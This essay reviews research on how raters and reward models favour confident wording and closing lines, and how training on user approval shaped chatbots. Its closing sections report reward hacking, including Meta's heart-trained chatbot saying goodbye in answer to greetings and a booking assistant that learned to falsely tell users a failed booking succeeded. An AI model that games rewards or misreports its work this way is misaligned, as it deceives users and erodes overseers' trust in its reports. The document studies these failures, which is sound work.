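The cold-water experiment could test endings because the researchers controlled the whole experience. A similar experiment with an assistant would keep the turns the same and change only their order. Participants could put eight unrelated questions to an assistant that gives prepared answers, seven good and one plainly poor. The poor answer would come second for a randomly chosen half of the participants and last for the other half. The questions have to be unrelated because moving a turn in an ordinary conversation would leave other turns referring to things nobody had said yet. Everyone would see all eight answers before rating the session, so nobody could leave early because of the poor one. If the group that got the poor answer last gave lower ratings on average, the answer's position would be the reason.

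Such a study needn't be large. Suppose a good answer is worth 4 points out of 5 and the poor one 2, and raters give the last answer a weight of 0.25, twice an equal share, and weight the other seven equally. The average rating would then be 3.5 if the poor answer came last and about 3.79 if it came second. Final scores in Smith and colleagues' study had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3. With a standard deviation of 1, about 190 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Asking the main groups to rate every answer would be a mistake, because it would make people pay more attention to each turn than they normally do.

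A second version would test the effect of pleasantries. All participants would have the same conversation, including the same wrong answer. One group would also get a warm closing line, another would get the same line halfway through, and a third would get no such line. The halfway group is needed because people may like warmth wherever it appears. If the line raised ratings equally in both places, the assistant would have an incentive to be warm throughout, and end-weighting would not explain the increase. If it raised ratings more at the end, that would be the effect the Tartan team thought it had seen, and the user's own parting words would not have determined who got the friendly goodbye.

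## Whether annotators prefer confident wording

A closing such as "In short, it works" could also raise a rating because raters prefer confident wording, even if they give the last line no extra weight. Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are true. Researchers have studied how assertiveness affects raters more thoroughly than they have studied endings.

### Errors that raters miss in assertive text

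Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first examined what a single quality score measures. They collected 900 texts, mostly from four language models: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The team used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misstating something in the request, such as a detail of the article to be summarised.

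Workers may have cared about facts but failed to notice the errors. They agreed less with each other about factual errors than about refusals, which are easy to spot. They also reported more factual errors in a text when the researchers showed it under the wrong prompt, even though the prompt doesn't change whether the text's facts are true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and then find errors to match it.

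Their main experiment varied the tone through a hidden instruction, which told the model either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. Two other instructions asked for simpler or more complex language, and some outputs had no extra instruction. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations, including quality checks, on 1,500 outputs from five models. One group of workers scored quality, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The groups had to be separate because, as the team confirmed, looking for particular errors changes the quality score a person gives afterwards.

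Telling a model to sound confident might also make it less accurate, so the authors checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate its true rate.

| Instruction to the model | Texts in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Texts in which the authors found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

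Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the authors did in ordinary text, more than half as many in cautious text, and less than a tenth as many in assertive text. The cautious texts contained fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet workers reported more errors in them. Misstatements of the request followed the same pattern. The workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

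The standard here is the authors' own judgements, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. The samples are also small. If the 300 checked examples were spread evenly over the five versions, each of the authors' percentages is based on about 60 texts, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. But when the team grouped all the outputs by how assertive they seemed to readers, instead of by the instructions, workers again reported fewer errors in the more assertive ones.

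For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly or with deliberate errors, edited the answers by hand where needed, and asked crowdworkers to choose between pairs. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Correct answers of about 100 words scored 1091 on the Elo scale used in chess, and answers of that length with roughly three major factual errors scored 1025. That gap means a worker would prefer the correct answer only about 59% of the time. Correct answers half as long scored 970, below the longer answers with major errors. In a smaller sample of expert judgements, the long correct answers scored 270 points above those with major errors.

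### What the correlation with quality leaves open

In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings of assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, which is high for judgements by different people. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or, as Hosking and colleagues point out, better answers may strike readers as more assertive. For example, a recipe that gives quantities and clear steps sounds surer than one that rambles. Using separate groups of raters prevents one person's general impression from affecting both numbers, but a good recipe could still lead one person to rate it highly for quality and another to rate it highly for assertiveness.

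The wording of the question makes this more likely. Workers had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and judging how persuasive a text is comes close to judging how good it is. One of the three tasks was to write a compelling product description, where an assertive tone is part of doing the task well.

The hidden instructions are better evidence about cause because the researchers chose them. Outputs written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than ordinary ones, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised refusals of reasonable requests from 3.5% to 24%, and users have good reason to give a low score when they get no answer. The researchers left refusals out of their analysis of missed errors, and including them made little difference to its conclusions. The experiment is fairly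 good evidence that an assertive tone hides errors, but weaker evidence that the tone itself raises the quality score.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker still, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores by another method. So both models had learned from human preferences, and they also differed in size, training data and developer. A proper test would train the same starting model both ways. The pattern is also uneven in the paper's own examples. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command gave a recipe, while Llama 2, with no instruction about tone, warned that making it at home might be illegal.

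### A dislike of hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for confident wording in four preference datasets, one of them labelled synthetic, that developers had used to train a reward model. They searched for phrases that express certainty ("I'm sure it's") and for hedges ("I think it's"). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if annotators liked certainty. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

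So the annotators disliked hedging but didn't reward explicit claims of certainty. Training on their ratings would therefore encourage an assistant to leave caveats like "but I haven't checked this" out of its closings, rather than to add claims like "I am completely certain."

The reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more strongly than the annotators did. Zhou and colleagues gave it short replies to questions about capital cities, phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, phrases of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges would mean that annotators choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time, but the preference in the data is mild. The comparison is rough, because a hedge makes up most of a one-line reply but only a small part of the longer texts that annotators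 usually judge. Still, a reward model can evidently exaggerate a preference before the assistant's own training begins.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from before and after RLHF. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the RLHF version used more phrases of certainty than hedges. Base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way. These comparisons are better than the one between Llama 2 and Command because each stays within one model family, though a company may change other things between versions.

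### A confidence score on the last line

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a test of closings. The researchers took pairs of answers, one good and one bad, from a standard test of reward models and added a last line such as "Confidence: 9". When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high number above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. When the bad answer had a high number and the good answer a low one, the models picked the bad answer much more often than they did without the added lines.

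The team then trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, and measured their calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

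Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B are mixed. When the model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, the error fell on four of six tests. Part of the explanation is that PPO also made the model more accurate, which closes the gap even if the model states the same high confidence as before. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. Adding the published figures gives the following estimates for Llama3-8B:

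| Test | Confidence before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with requests for confidence | Accuracy of that last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 93% | 94% | 100% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 87% | 89% | 99% | 44% |
| Professional knowledge | 91% | 91% | 100% | 50% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 98% | 99% | 100% | 10% |

In ordinary PPO, the training prompts included no request for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference had little chance to affect the scores, and confidence barely rose. In the other version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included that request, and the trained model reported almost complete confidence in every answer. On the maths test it got one answer in ten right, and the figures imply that it reported full confidence every time.

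In a further comparison, Leng and colleagues kept the prompts that asked for confidence but adjusted the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Calibration error fell on all six tests, on CommonsenseQA from 0.22 to 0.12, with almost the same accuracy. So the original reward model's bias towards high confidence scores had caused much of the overconfidence. With Mistral-7B and a different reward model, though, average confidence on CommonsenseQA rose only from about 94% to 95%, so the size of the effect varies a good deal.

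This is good evidence that an assistant can learn a preference for a confident last line from a reward model. But it concerns a number that the prompt asked for, and no human rater judged the last lines.

### Reward models, judges and assistants since 2025

Companies have long since replaced the models used in these studies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on five reward models, four near the state of the art among public ones and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. They compared the same answer introduced with "The answer is…" and with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should prefer the hedged version when the answer is wrong, but all five significantly preferred the direct one. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at picking the right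 one dropped by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues also ended each answer with a label of low, medium or high confidence. They tested whether a reward model preferred the high label more on questions where it could pick out the right answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always went together. The highest correlation among the five models was 0.35, and the older model's was close to zero.

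Developers can change such biases when they try. Older reward models favoured long answers, and developers curated training data to remove that bias. Some newer models mark down long answers, even correct ones. The same models still penalise hedging. The tests used only questions with checkable answers. The reward models used for ChatGPT and Claude are not public and may differ from those tested.

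Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and these judges have shown the same preference for confident wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that contained phrases about how confident the answer was, especially expressions of uncertainty. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scoring job interviews gave hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. Three methods of reducing the bias helped overall, but some models kept the bias or became more biased.

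A developer can also ask a judge for the opposite. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method of producing preference data, uses an honesty scale that gives the lowest rating to answers that are confident and entirely wrong. The highest rating goes both to answers that are correct and confident and to answers that express uncertainty precisely. A judge may not follow such a scale, given how the others behaved.

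Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in May 2026. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones.

The team also asked each question with its subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged wrong guesses about as often as wrong answers to the complete questions.

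Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Nearly all the unhedged ones were plain or mildly qualified statements, as one would expect if training had discouraged hedges without encouraging emphatic claims. But Sadi and colleagues didn't test what caused the pattern. They told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and the instruction to be concise may itself have removed hedges. Models in 2026 still often sound sure when they are wrong, but this study can't show how much of that comes from raters.

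### When confidence helps

Confidence isn't a fault in itself. Users need to know how far to trust an answer before they act on it, and an assistant that hedges everything doesn't help them judge. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer, or they could look the answer up without gaining or losing a point. Each version of the game had 25 players and 50 questions.

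When the assistant sounded sure only of right answers and hedged only wrong ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In a second version, it sounded sure of five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though the assistant's wording was reliable by then. In a third version, it instead hedged five right answers among the first 20. Players did even worse in those rounds, at 66%, but recovered to 98% afterwards, so overconfidence had the longer-lasting effect.

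In a preliminary test, these players also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on explicit claims of certainty, so leaving out a hedge is enough to make an answer sound sure.

Hedges help only if they appear where the system is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to only the turns where the system was wrong, and acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system's own measure of uncertainty determined where the hedges went, some errors were left unhedged, and acceptance of those errors went from 56% to 62%. That rise is small enough to be chance, but hedges on other turns clearly did not protect against the unhedged errors.

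A model can also game a reward by hedging too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains an image-description model with a judge that compares individual claims. Because the model could score well by hedging systematically, the method cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance. Raters may therefore reward vagueness when they check every claim but confidence when they check none.

An invented example shows what happens when a rater can't check the answers. Two assistants give the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right. The calibrated assistant states 60 of them plainly, of which 54 are right, and hedges the other 40, of which 16 are right. The overconfident assistant states all 100 plainly. A rater who can't tell right from wrong gives 4 out of 5 to a plain answer and 3 to a hedged one. A rater who can tell gives 5 to a plain right answer, 4 to a hedged right one, 2 to a hedged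 wrong one and 1 to a plain wrong one. The user acts on plain answers and looks up the rest. She gains 1 point from acting on a right answer and loses 3 from acting on a wrong one.

| | Calibrated assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from a rater who can't check | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Average rating from a rater who checks everything | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| User's total points | 36 | −20 |

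The rater who can't check prefers the assistant that leaves the user 20 points worse off. A rater who checked some answers and guessed at the rest would have to check five in six before the calibrated assistant scored higher. That proportion depends on the invented ratings, but Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers probably checked far fewer, since they reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the authors found.

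The example also shows when a hedge is unnecessary. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. On average, answering scores better than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%, so the calibrated assistant was right to flag answers that had only a 40% chance of being correct. If a wrong answer loses half a point, the threshold falls to 33%. The user should then act on the doubtful answers too, and she would score 55 points with the overconfident assistant and 51 with the calibrated one. Raters may therefore be right to dislike hedges on low-stakes questions.

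### From whole answers to closings

None of the experiments with people changed only the closing. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole outputs, and the phrases in Zhou and colleagues' game came before the answer. The two experiments that put confidence at the end used reward models as the raters, and neither moved the same line to the beginning for comparison. The idea that a confident summary hides the errors in a cautious reply is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. If the body says that two studies disagree and the summary says "In short, it works", a rater might notice the contradiction and give a lower rating, or might skim the body and take the summary as the answer. An agent's false report of success is probably more likely to go unnoticed, since the user may never see the work that contradicts it.

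The missing test would keep the body of each reply fixed and change one sentence. Half the replies would contain a factual error and half would be correct. Each would have three versions: one ending with a confident summary, one beginning with that same summary, and one ending with an accurate statement of the remaining doubt. Separate groups would score quality and mark errors, as in Hosking and colleagues' study.

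If the confident ending raised scores only for correct replies, raters would be rewarding justified confidence, but if it raised them equally for wrong replies, training on those scores would reward overselling. Comparing the two positions would show whether a confident claim raises scores more at the end of a reply than in the first line.

Training can enlarge a slight preference, so the test should be able to detect one. It takes about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference between two versions at the 5% significance level. Hosking and colleagues collected several times that many annotations.

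## The Meta experiment that trained a chatbot on heart reactions

Preferences in raters and reward models matter only if training passes them on to the assistant. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained versions of the company's chatbot on reactions from ordinary users, released these versions to the public, and measured what changed, including how often each version said goodbye.

### From hearts to a reward

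Users of Meta AI can press and hold one of its messages and choose a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the product on the first day, but people who like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so the result doesn't show that earning hearts keeps users.

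The reward model was a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, trained to predict whether a reply would get a heart. On the unadjusted logs, it could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore raised the share of hearted replies to 10% of the million training examples.

The finished model predicted hearts well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates Meta saw when it tested those versions on users. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, even though users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. Its highest-scoring replies were often emotional, and many were farewells.

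Han and colleagues then trained a larger Llama 3 model on three goals: helpfulness as judged by annotators, safety, and predicted hearts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with the usual drift penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions of the model, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

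Each goal had its own prompts, so the replies scored on hearts weren't also scored on helpfulness, and a needless goodbye in them wasn't penalised as unhelpful. Helpfulness training could only discourage the habit indirectly, through other prompts.

### Three versions with live users

Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
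|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending in a follow-up question | – | about half as many | about half as many |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

The 28% increase has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. For the 9.7% increase, the interval is about 1% to 19%, so the true effect could be very small. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although one user may write dozens.

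Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the weight-0 version's reply in about 56% of comparisons. The loss is modest, and it is a prediction, since no annotators compared the versions directly. Safety violations on a set of test prompts also rose, from 11.4% to 12.8% and 12.7%.

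In one of the paper's examples, a user told the assistant that their day was going badly. The weight-0 version sympathised and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The weight-0.1 version also sympathised, but instead of asking that question, it said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources.

Another user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation. The weight-0 version returned the greeting and asked whether it could help. The weight-0.1 version replied, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you," and wished the user a wonderful day. Han and colleagues comment that this feels like reward hacking, or raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. Yet in their summary of results, they list the weight-0.1 version as free of visible reward hacking, apparently because it didn't repeat its goodbyes.

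The weight-0.3 version did repeat them. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said "Bye!" and "take care" in reply after reply. It also said "Bye!" to a user who had only typed "ok". This happened most often when the user's message had no clear request.

### Why a goodbye predicts a heart

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues connect this with users often giving a heart to close a conversation. When a user says they are leaving, the assistant says goodbye, and the user may also give a heart. Leaving then causes both the goodbye and the heart, so the two go together even if no user likes the goodbye itself.

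In an invented example, a million replies receive 1,000 hearts. Of these replies, 100,000 go to users who are about to leave, and these receive 200 hearts, a rate of 0.2%. The other 900,000 receive 800 hearts, or 0.09%. The assistant says goodbye to only some of the departing users, and those users are no more likely to give a heart than the ones who leave without a goodbye. Replies with a goodbye still receive hearts at twice the average rate of 0.1%, even though saying goodbye to every departing user would not increase the number of hearts.

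The real goodbyes may have had some effect themselves, since a warm farewell could prompt a heart that a plain "You're welcome" wouldn't. The doubled rate doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A good enough reward model could avoid the mistake. Its input includes the earlier turns, so it could learn that the user's "thanks, goodnight" makes a heart likely whatever the assistant says next. The four candidate replies all answer the same message, so their scores would rise equally and the goodbye would have no advantage in training. It would gain one only if the reward model attributed some of the heart's likelihood to the reply itself.

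The reward model can easily make this error because the logs contain few examples of what users do when they say hello and get a farewell. An ordinary assistant says goodbye almost only when a goodbye is suitable, so the reward model has to extrapolate from those cases. Nobody has shown directly that this happened inside Meta's model, but it would explain why a farewell in answer to a greeting scored well.

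Han and colleagues recognised that a reaction late in a conversation might be due to the user's messages or to earlier replies. They ran a check on a public dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of replies. They kept one reply from each pair at random, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model on these single replies. This model was only about 3% less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on the full pairs.

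That is reassuring about using single replies, but not about using hearts. The team chose which reply to keep at random, so every prompt was equally likely to come with an accepted reply or a rejected one. With hearts, a user's "goodnight" changes the chance of a positive label before the assistant has replied. The check removed this link between the situation and the label, which is what makes goodbyes look valuable.

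This differs from the end-weighting in the cold-water experiment. A heart applies to one message, and the user who gives it doesn't have to remember or average anything. The bias arises because people tend to react at a particular moment. It would exist even if people rating whole conversations weighed each turn equally.

Another team at Meta found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings when training the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an "ending bias": users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common.

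Nie and colleagues also noticed that users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but do give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favours wordy answers over questions. If hearts work the same way, this could partly explain why Han and colleagues' trained versions asked half as many closing questions. Nie and colleagues give no figures for either pattern, so their strength is unknown.

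### How much the goodbyes explain

The increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies looks small, but it multiplies the odds of a goodbye by about four:

$$\frac{0.028/0.972}{0.0072/0.9928} \approx 4.0, \qquad \ln 4.0 \approx 1.4$$

In the exponential formula given earlier, this corresponds to an effective $d/\beta$ of about 1.4.

The figure is only an illustration, because the formula describes the best possible policy for a single fixed reward, whereas Meta trained for a limited number of steps, on three goals with separate prompts, by picking the best of four replies. The weight-0.1 version said goodbye in 2.0% of its replies, which corresponds to a $d/\beta$ of about 1.0. If tripling the weight on hearts had tripled this value, the weight-0.3 version would have said goodbye in about 14% of its replies, but it did so in only 2.8%.

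Some of the goodbyes may also be copies of earlier ones. A language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far, so each "Bye!" in a repetitive conversation makes another more likely. Nie and colleagues showed this kind of effect with emojis. They removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer directly raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that a model can pick up a pattern from earlier turns and amplify it even when the reward model does not reward it.

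The extra goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. Suppose that saying "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Per million replies, the weight-0.3 version included the word in about 20,800 more replies than the weight-0 version, which would add about 21 hearts. The actual gain was about 280, so the goodbyes would explain roughly 7% of it. The team counted only replies with the word "bye", so the share could be somewhat higher if other farewells, such as "take care", also became more common and attracted hearts.

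A more cheerful tone throughout is a more plausible explanation for the increase in hearts. A sentiment classifier rated the trained versions as more positive, and the team found more exclamation marks when they read the replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users may value warmth for its own sake. But tone and goodbyes always changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

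The increase in goodbyes is still useful evidence for the argument about endings, because it shows that training on user reactions can lead a chatbot to use a closing where it makes no sense, even when hearts have a small weight in the reward compared with helpfulness and safety. A reward model that scores true and false answers almost the same wouldn't discourage a false "In short, it works" either, though Han and colleagues didn't measure whether such closings became more common.

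The Meta researchers suggest that this kind of reward hacking may trade long-term engagement for short-term approval. They report hearts for the trained versions but not whether users came back, although they had chosen hearts as a signal that users would return.

### When the reward is another message

A user can heart a farewell without writing another message, so a signal based on hearts can reward it. If the signal comes from the user's next message, a farewell that ends the conversation gets no reward.

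In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024), Pang, Roller and colleagues tested signals of this kind with BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. They trained classifiers on logs containing 3.1 million of its messages to predict how a user would respond. One predicted whether the user would reply, another whether the user's next message would have at least 20 words, and others whether it would be positive or joyful. For each new reply, the system generated 20 candidates and chose the one with the best predicted response. The chatbot received no further training.

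The table compares some of these signals with the ordinary chatbot. It also includes a control that chose among the 20 candidates by the probability the chatbot assigned to each, without using any information about users' responses. Crowdworkers compared each method with the ordinary chatbot, and the preference column gives the percentage of comparisons the method won minus the percentage it lost.

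| How the system chose a reply | Preference | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| Most probable candidate (control) | +3 | 43% | 16% | 7% |
| User likely to reply | −1 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message likely to have 20 words or more | +12 | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Next message likely to be joyful, with 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

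Selecting for messages that drew a reply made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and crowdworkers did not like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking users into answering. Selecting for joyful messages halved the rate of controversial messages and improved the crowdworkers' ratings. The percentages for behaviour come from a language model judge, which agreed with the researchers on these questions more than 90% of the time.

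With every signal, the chatbot asked for information more often than before, in 41% to 60% of replies. Han and colleagues' trained versions instead asked about half as many closing questions. The different signals could plausibly explain this, because a question invites another message, unlike a goodbye. But the comparison is loose, because Pang and colleagues didn't count goodbyes and BlenderBot was a much smaller model than Meta's Llama. The control also reached 43%, so choosing among 20 candidates by any rule could account for much of the increase under some signals.

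Neither kind of signal works well when a user gets a correct answer and closes the app. A classifier that predicts whether the user will send another message counts this as a failure. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on real conversations, only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Hearts can record satisfaction at that point, but they can also encourage the assistant to act as if the user is already satisfied and ready to leave.

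### Training on a score for the whole conversation

Hearts and next messages are reactions to individual replies. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes training MILABOT on a score that users gave after a conversation, which is closer to the retrospective ratings in the original argument. MILABOT competed in the Alexa Prize, as Tartan did a year later. For the score, users rated how they felt about speaking with the bot again, according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018).

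MILABOT had a collection of smaller programs that each proposed a reply, and the team trained it to choose among them. The team began with about 200,000 crowdworker ratings of single replies. One method then continued training on a few thousand conversations that users had scored. It divided each score equally among the turns, so each turn in a ten-turn conversation rated 4 stars received 0.4. A turn received zero instead if the user's next message was negative.

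The team compared this method with one that practised in a simulation built from logged conversations, using the crowdworkers' ratings as its reward.

| Live test | Trained on users' final scores | Trained in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.86 | 3.15 |
| Second | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Third | 3.03 | 3.06 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, so training on the final scores brought no consistent advantage, but it made the system strongly favour safe, generic replies. The researchers didn't examine how conversations ended, and MILABOT could only choose from the replies its programs proposed, so it had little ability to produce a better goodbye.

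The final scores were also hard to learn from. In a related method, a reward model trained on 3,255 conversations predicted the scores of new ones with a rank correlation of only 0.19. The researchers offered several explanations, including speech-recognition errors and the user's mood. They also suggested, but didn't test, that one misunderstanding at the end could produce a very low score after an otherwise excellent conversation.

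### Later use of user reactions

Nie and colleagues worked on their characters from January 2024 into 2025, so their project overlapped with Han and colleagues' and wasn't a follow-up to it. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They kept only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of another message. They judged even these too easy to exploit as a direct reward, so they used them as extra scores when selecting replies for the model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators.

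The two signals Nie and colleagues kept probably conflict at the end of a conversation. A goodbye raises the predicted chance of a thumbs-up but should lower the predicted chance of another message. The researchers don't report whether using both signals limited how often the chatbot said goodbye.

They were also cautious because of a failure with the main reward. The twelfth version of their model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model for user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. When they released it to a sample of users, their measure of engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. They now treat an unusually high win rate as a warning and aim to keep it below 65%.

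*Learning through Discernment* (2026) trains a small language model on users' reactions to its work. It first filters out reactions that don't give a clear verdict on the result, then scores the rest from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for one that is exactly right. Silence, moving on without comment, and thanking the assistant for its effort don't count as verdicts, so even a warm sign-off like "thanks for trying, goodnight" would contribute nothing to training.

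## Experiments in which approval training produced false claims of success

The extra goodbyes in Meta's experiment were only out of place, but two other experiments found that training on approval can also produce false claims about an answer or a task. In one, a booking assistant learned to confirm bookings that had failed. In the other, models became better at getting people to accept wrong answers and faulty programs.

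### A booking that failed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Meta chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one task the model was a booking assistant for flights, hotels, restaurants and events. Each conversation started from a script in which the user made a request and the assistant asked for details, which the user supplied. The assistant then called a booking tool, which returned an error every time. The user couldn't see the tool or its error message. The model wrote the next reply, and the conversation could continue for one more exchange.

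In one example, a user wanted a table for two at a restaurant called Skyline Vista for an anniversary. The tool returned an error message stating that the restaurant's reservation system was unavailable, with an instruction not to give false information. After training, the assistant falsely told the user that it had "successfully booked a table" and wished the couple a wonderful time.

A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 as soon as it appeared, before a real customer could have discovered that there was no table booked. The team averaged the ratings in each conversation, labelled the highest-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which makes approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less probable without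 needing pairs of replies to compare. The updated model held new conversations, and the team repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

The simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and the model learned three ways to avoid mentioning it. It could claim that the booking had succeeded, suggest that the user might not want to book after all, or carry on asking for details as if nothing had happened. Williams and colleagues plot how often the first two occurred without stating percentages, but report that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The average rating rose from 2.91 to 8.28 although the tool failed every time before and after training, so the whole improvement came from what the model told the user.

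Training on a different task also produced false claims of success on the booking task. Williams and colleagues trained a separate model to advise people who were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication. This model had no training on bookings, but when the team tested it on the booking task, it consistently claimed success and received an average rating of 7.68.

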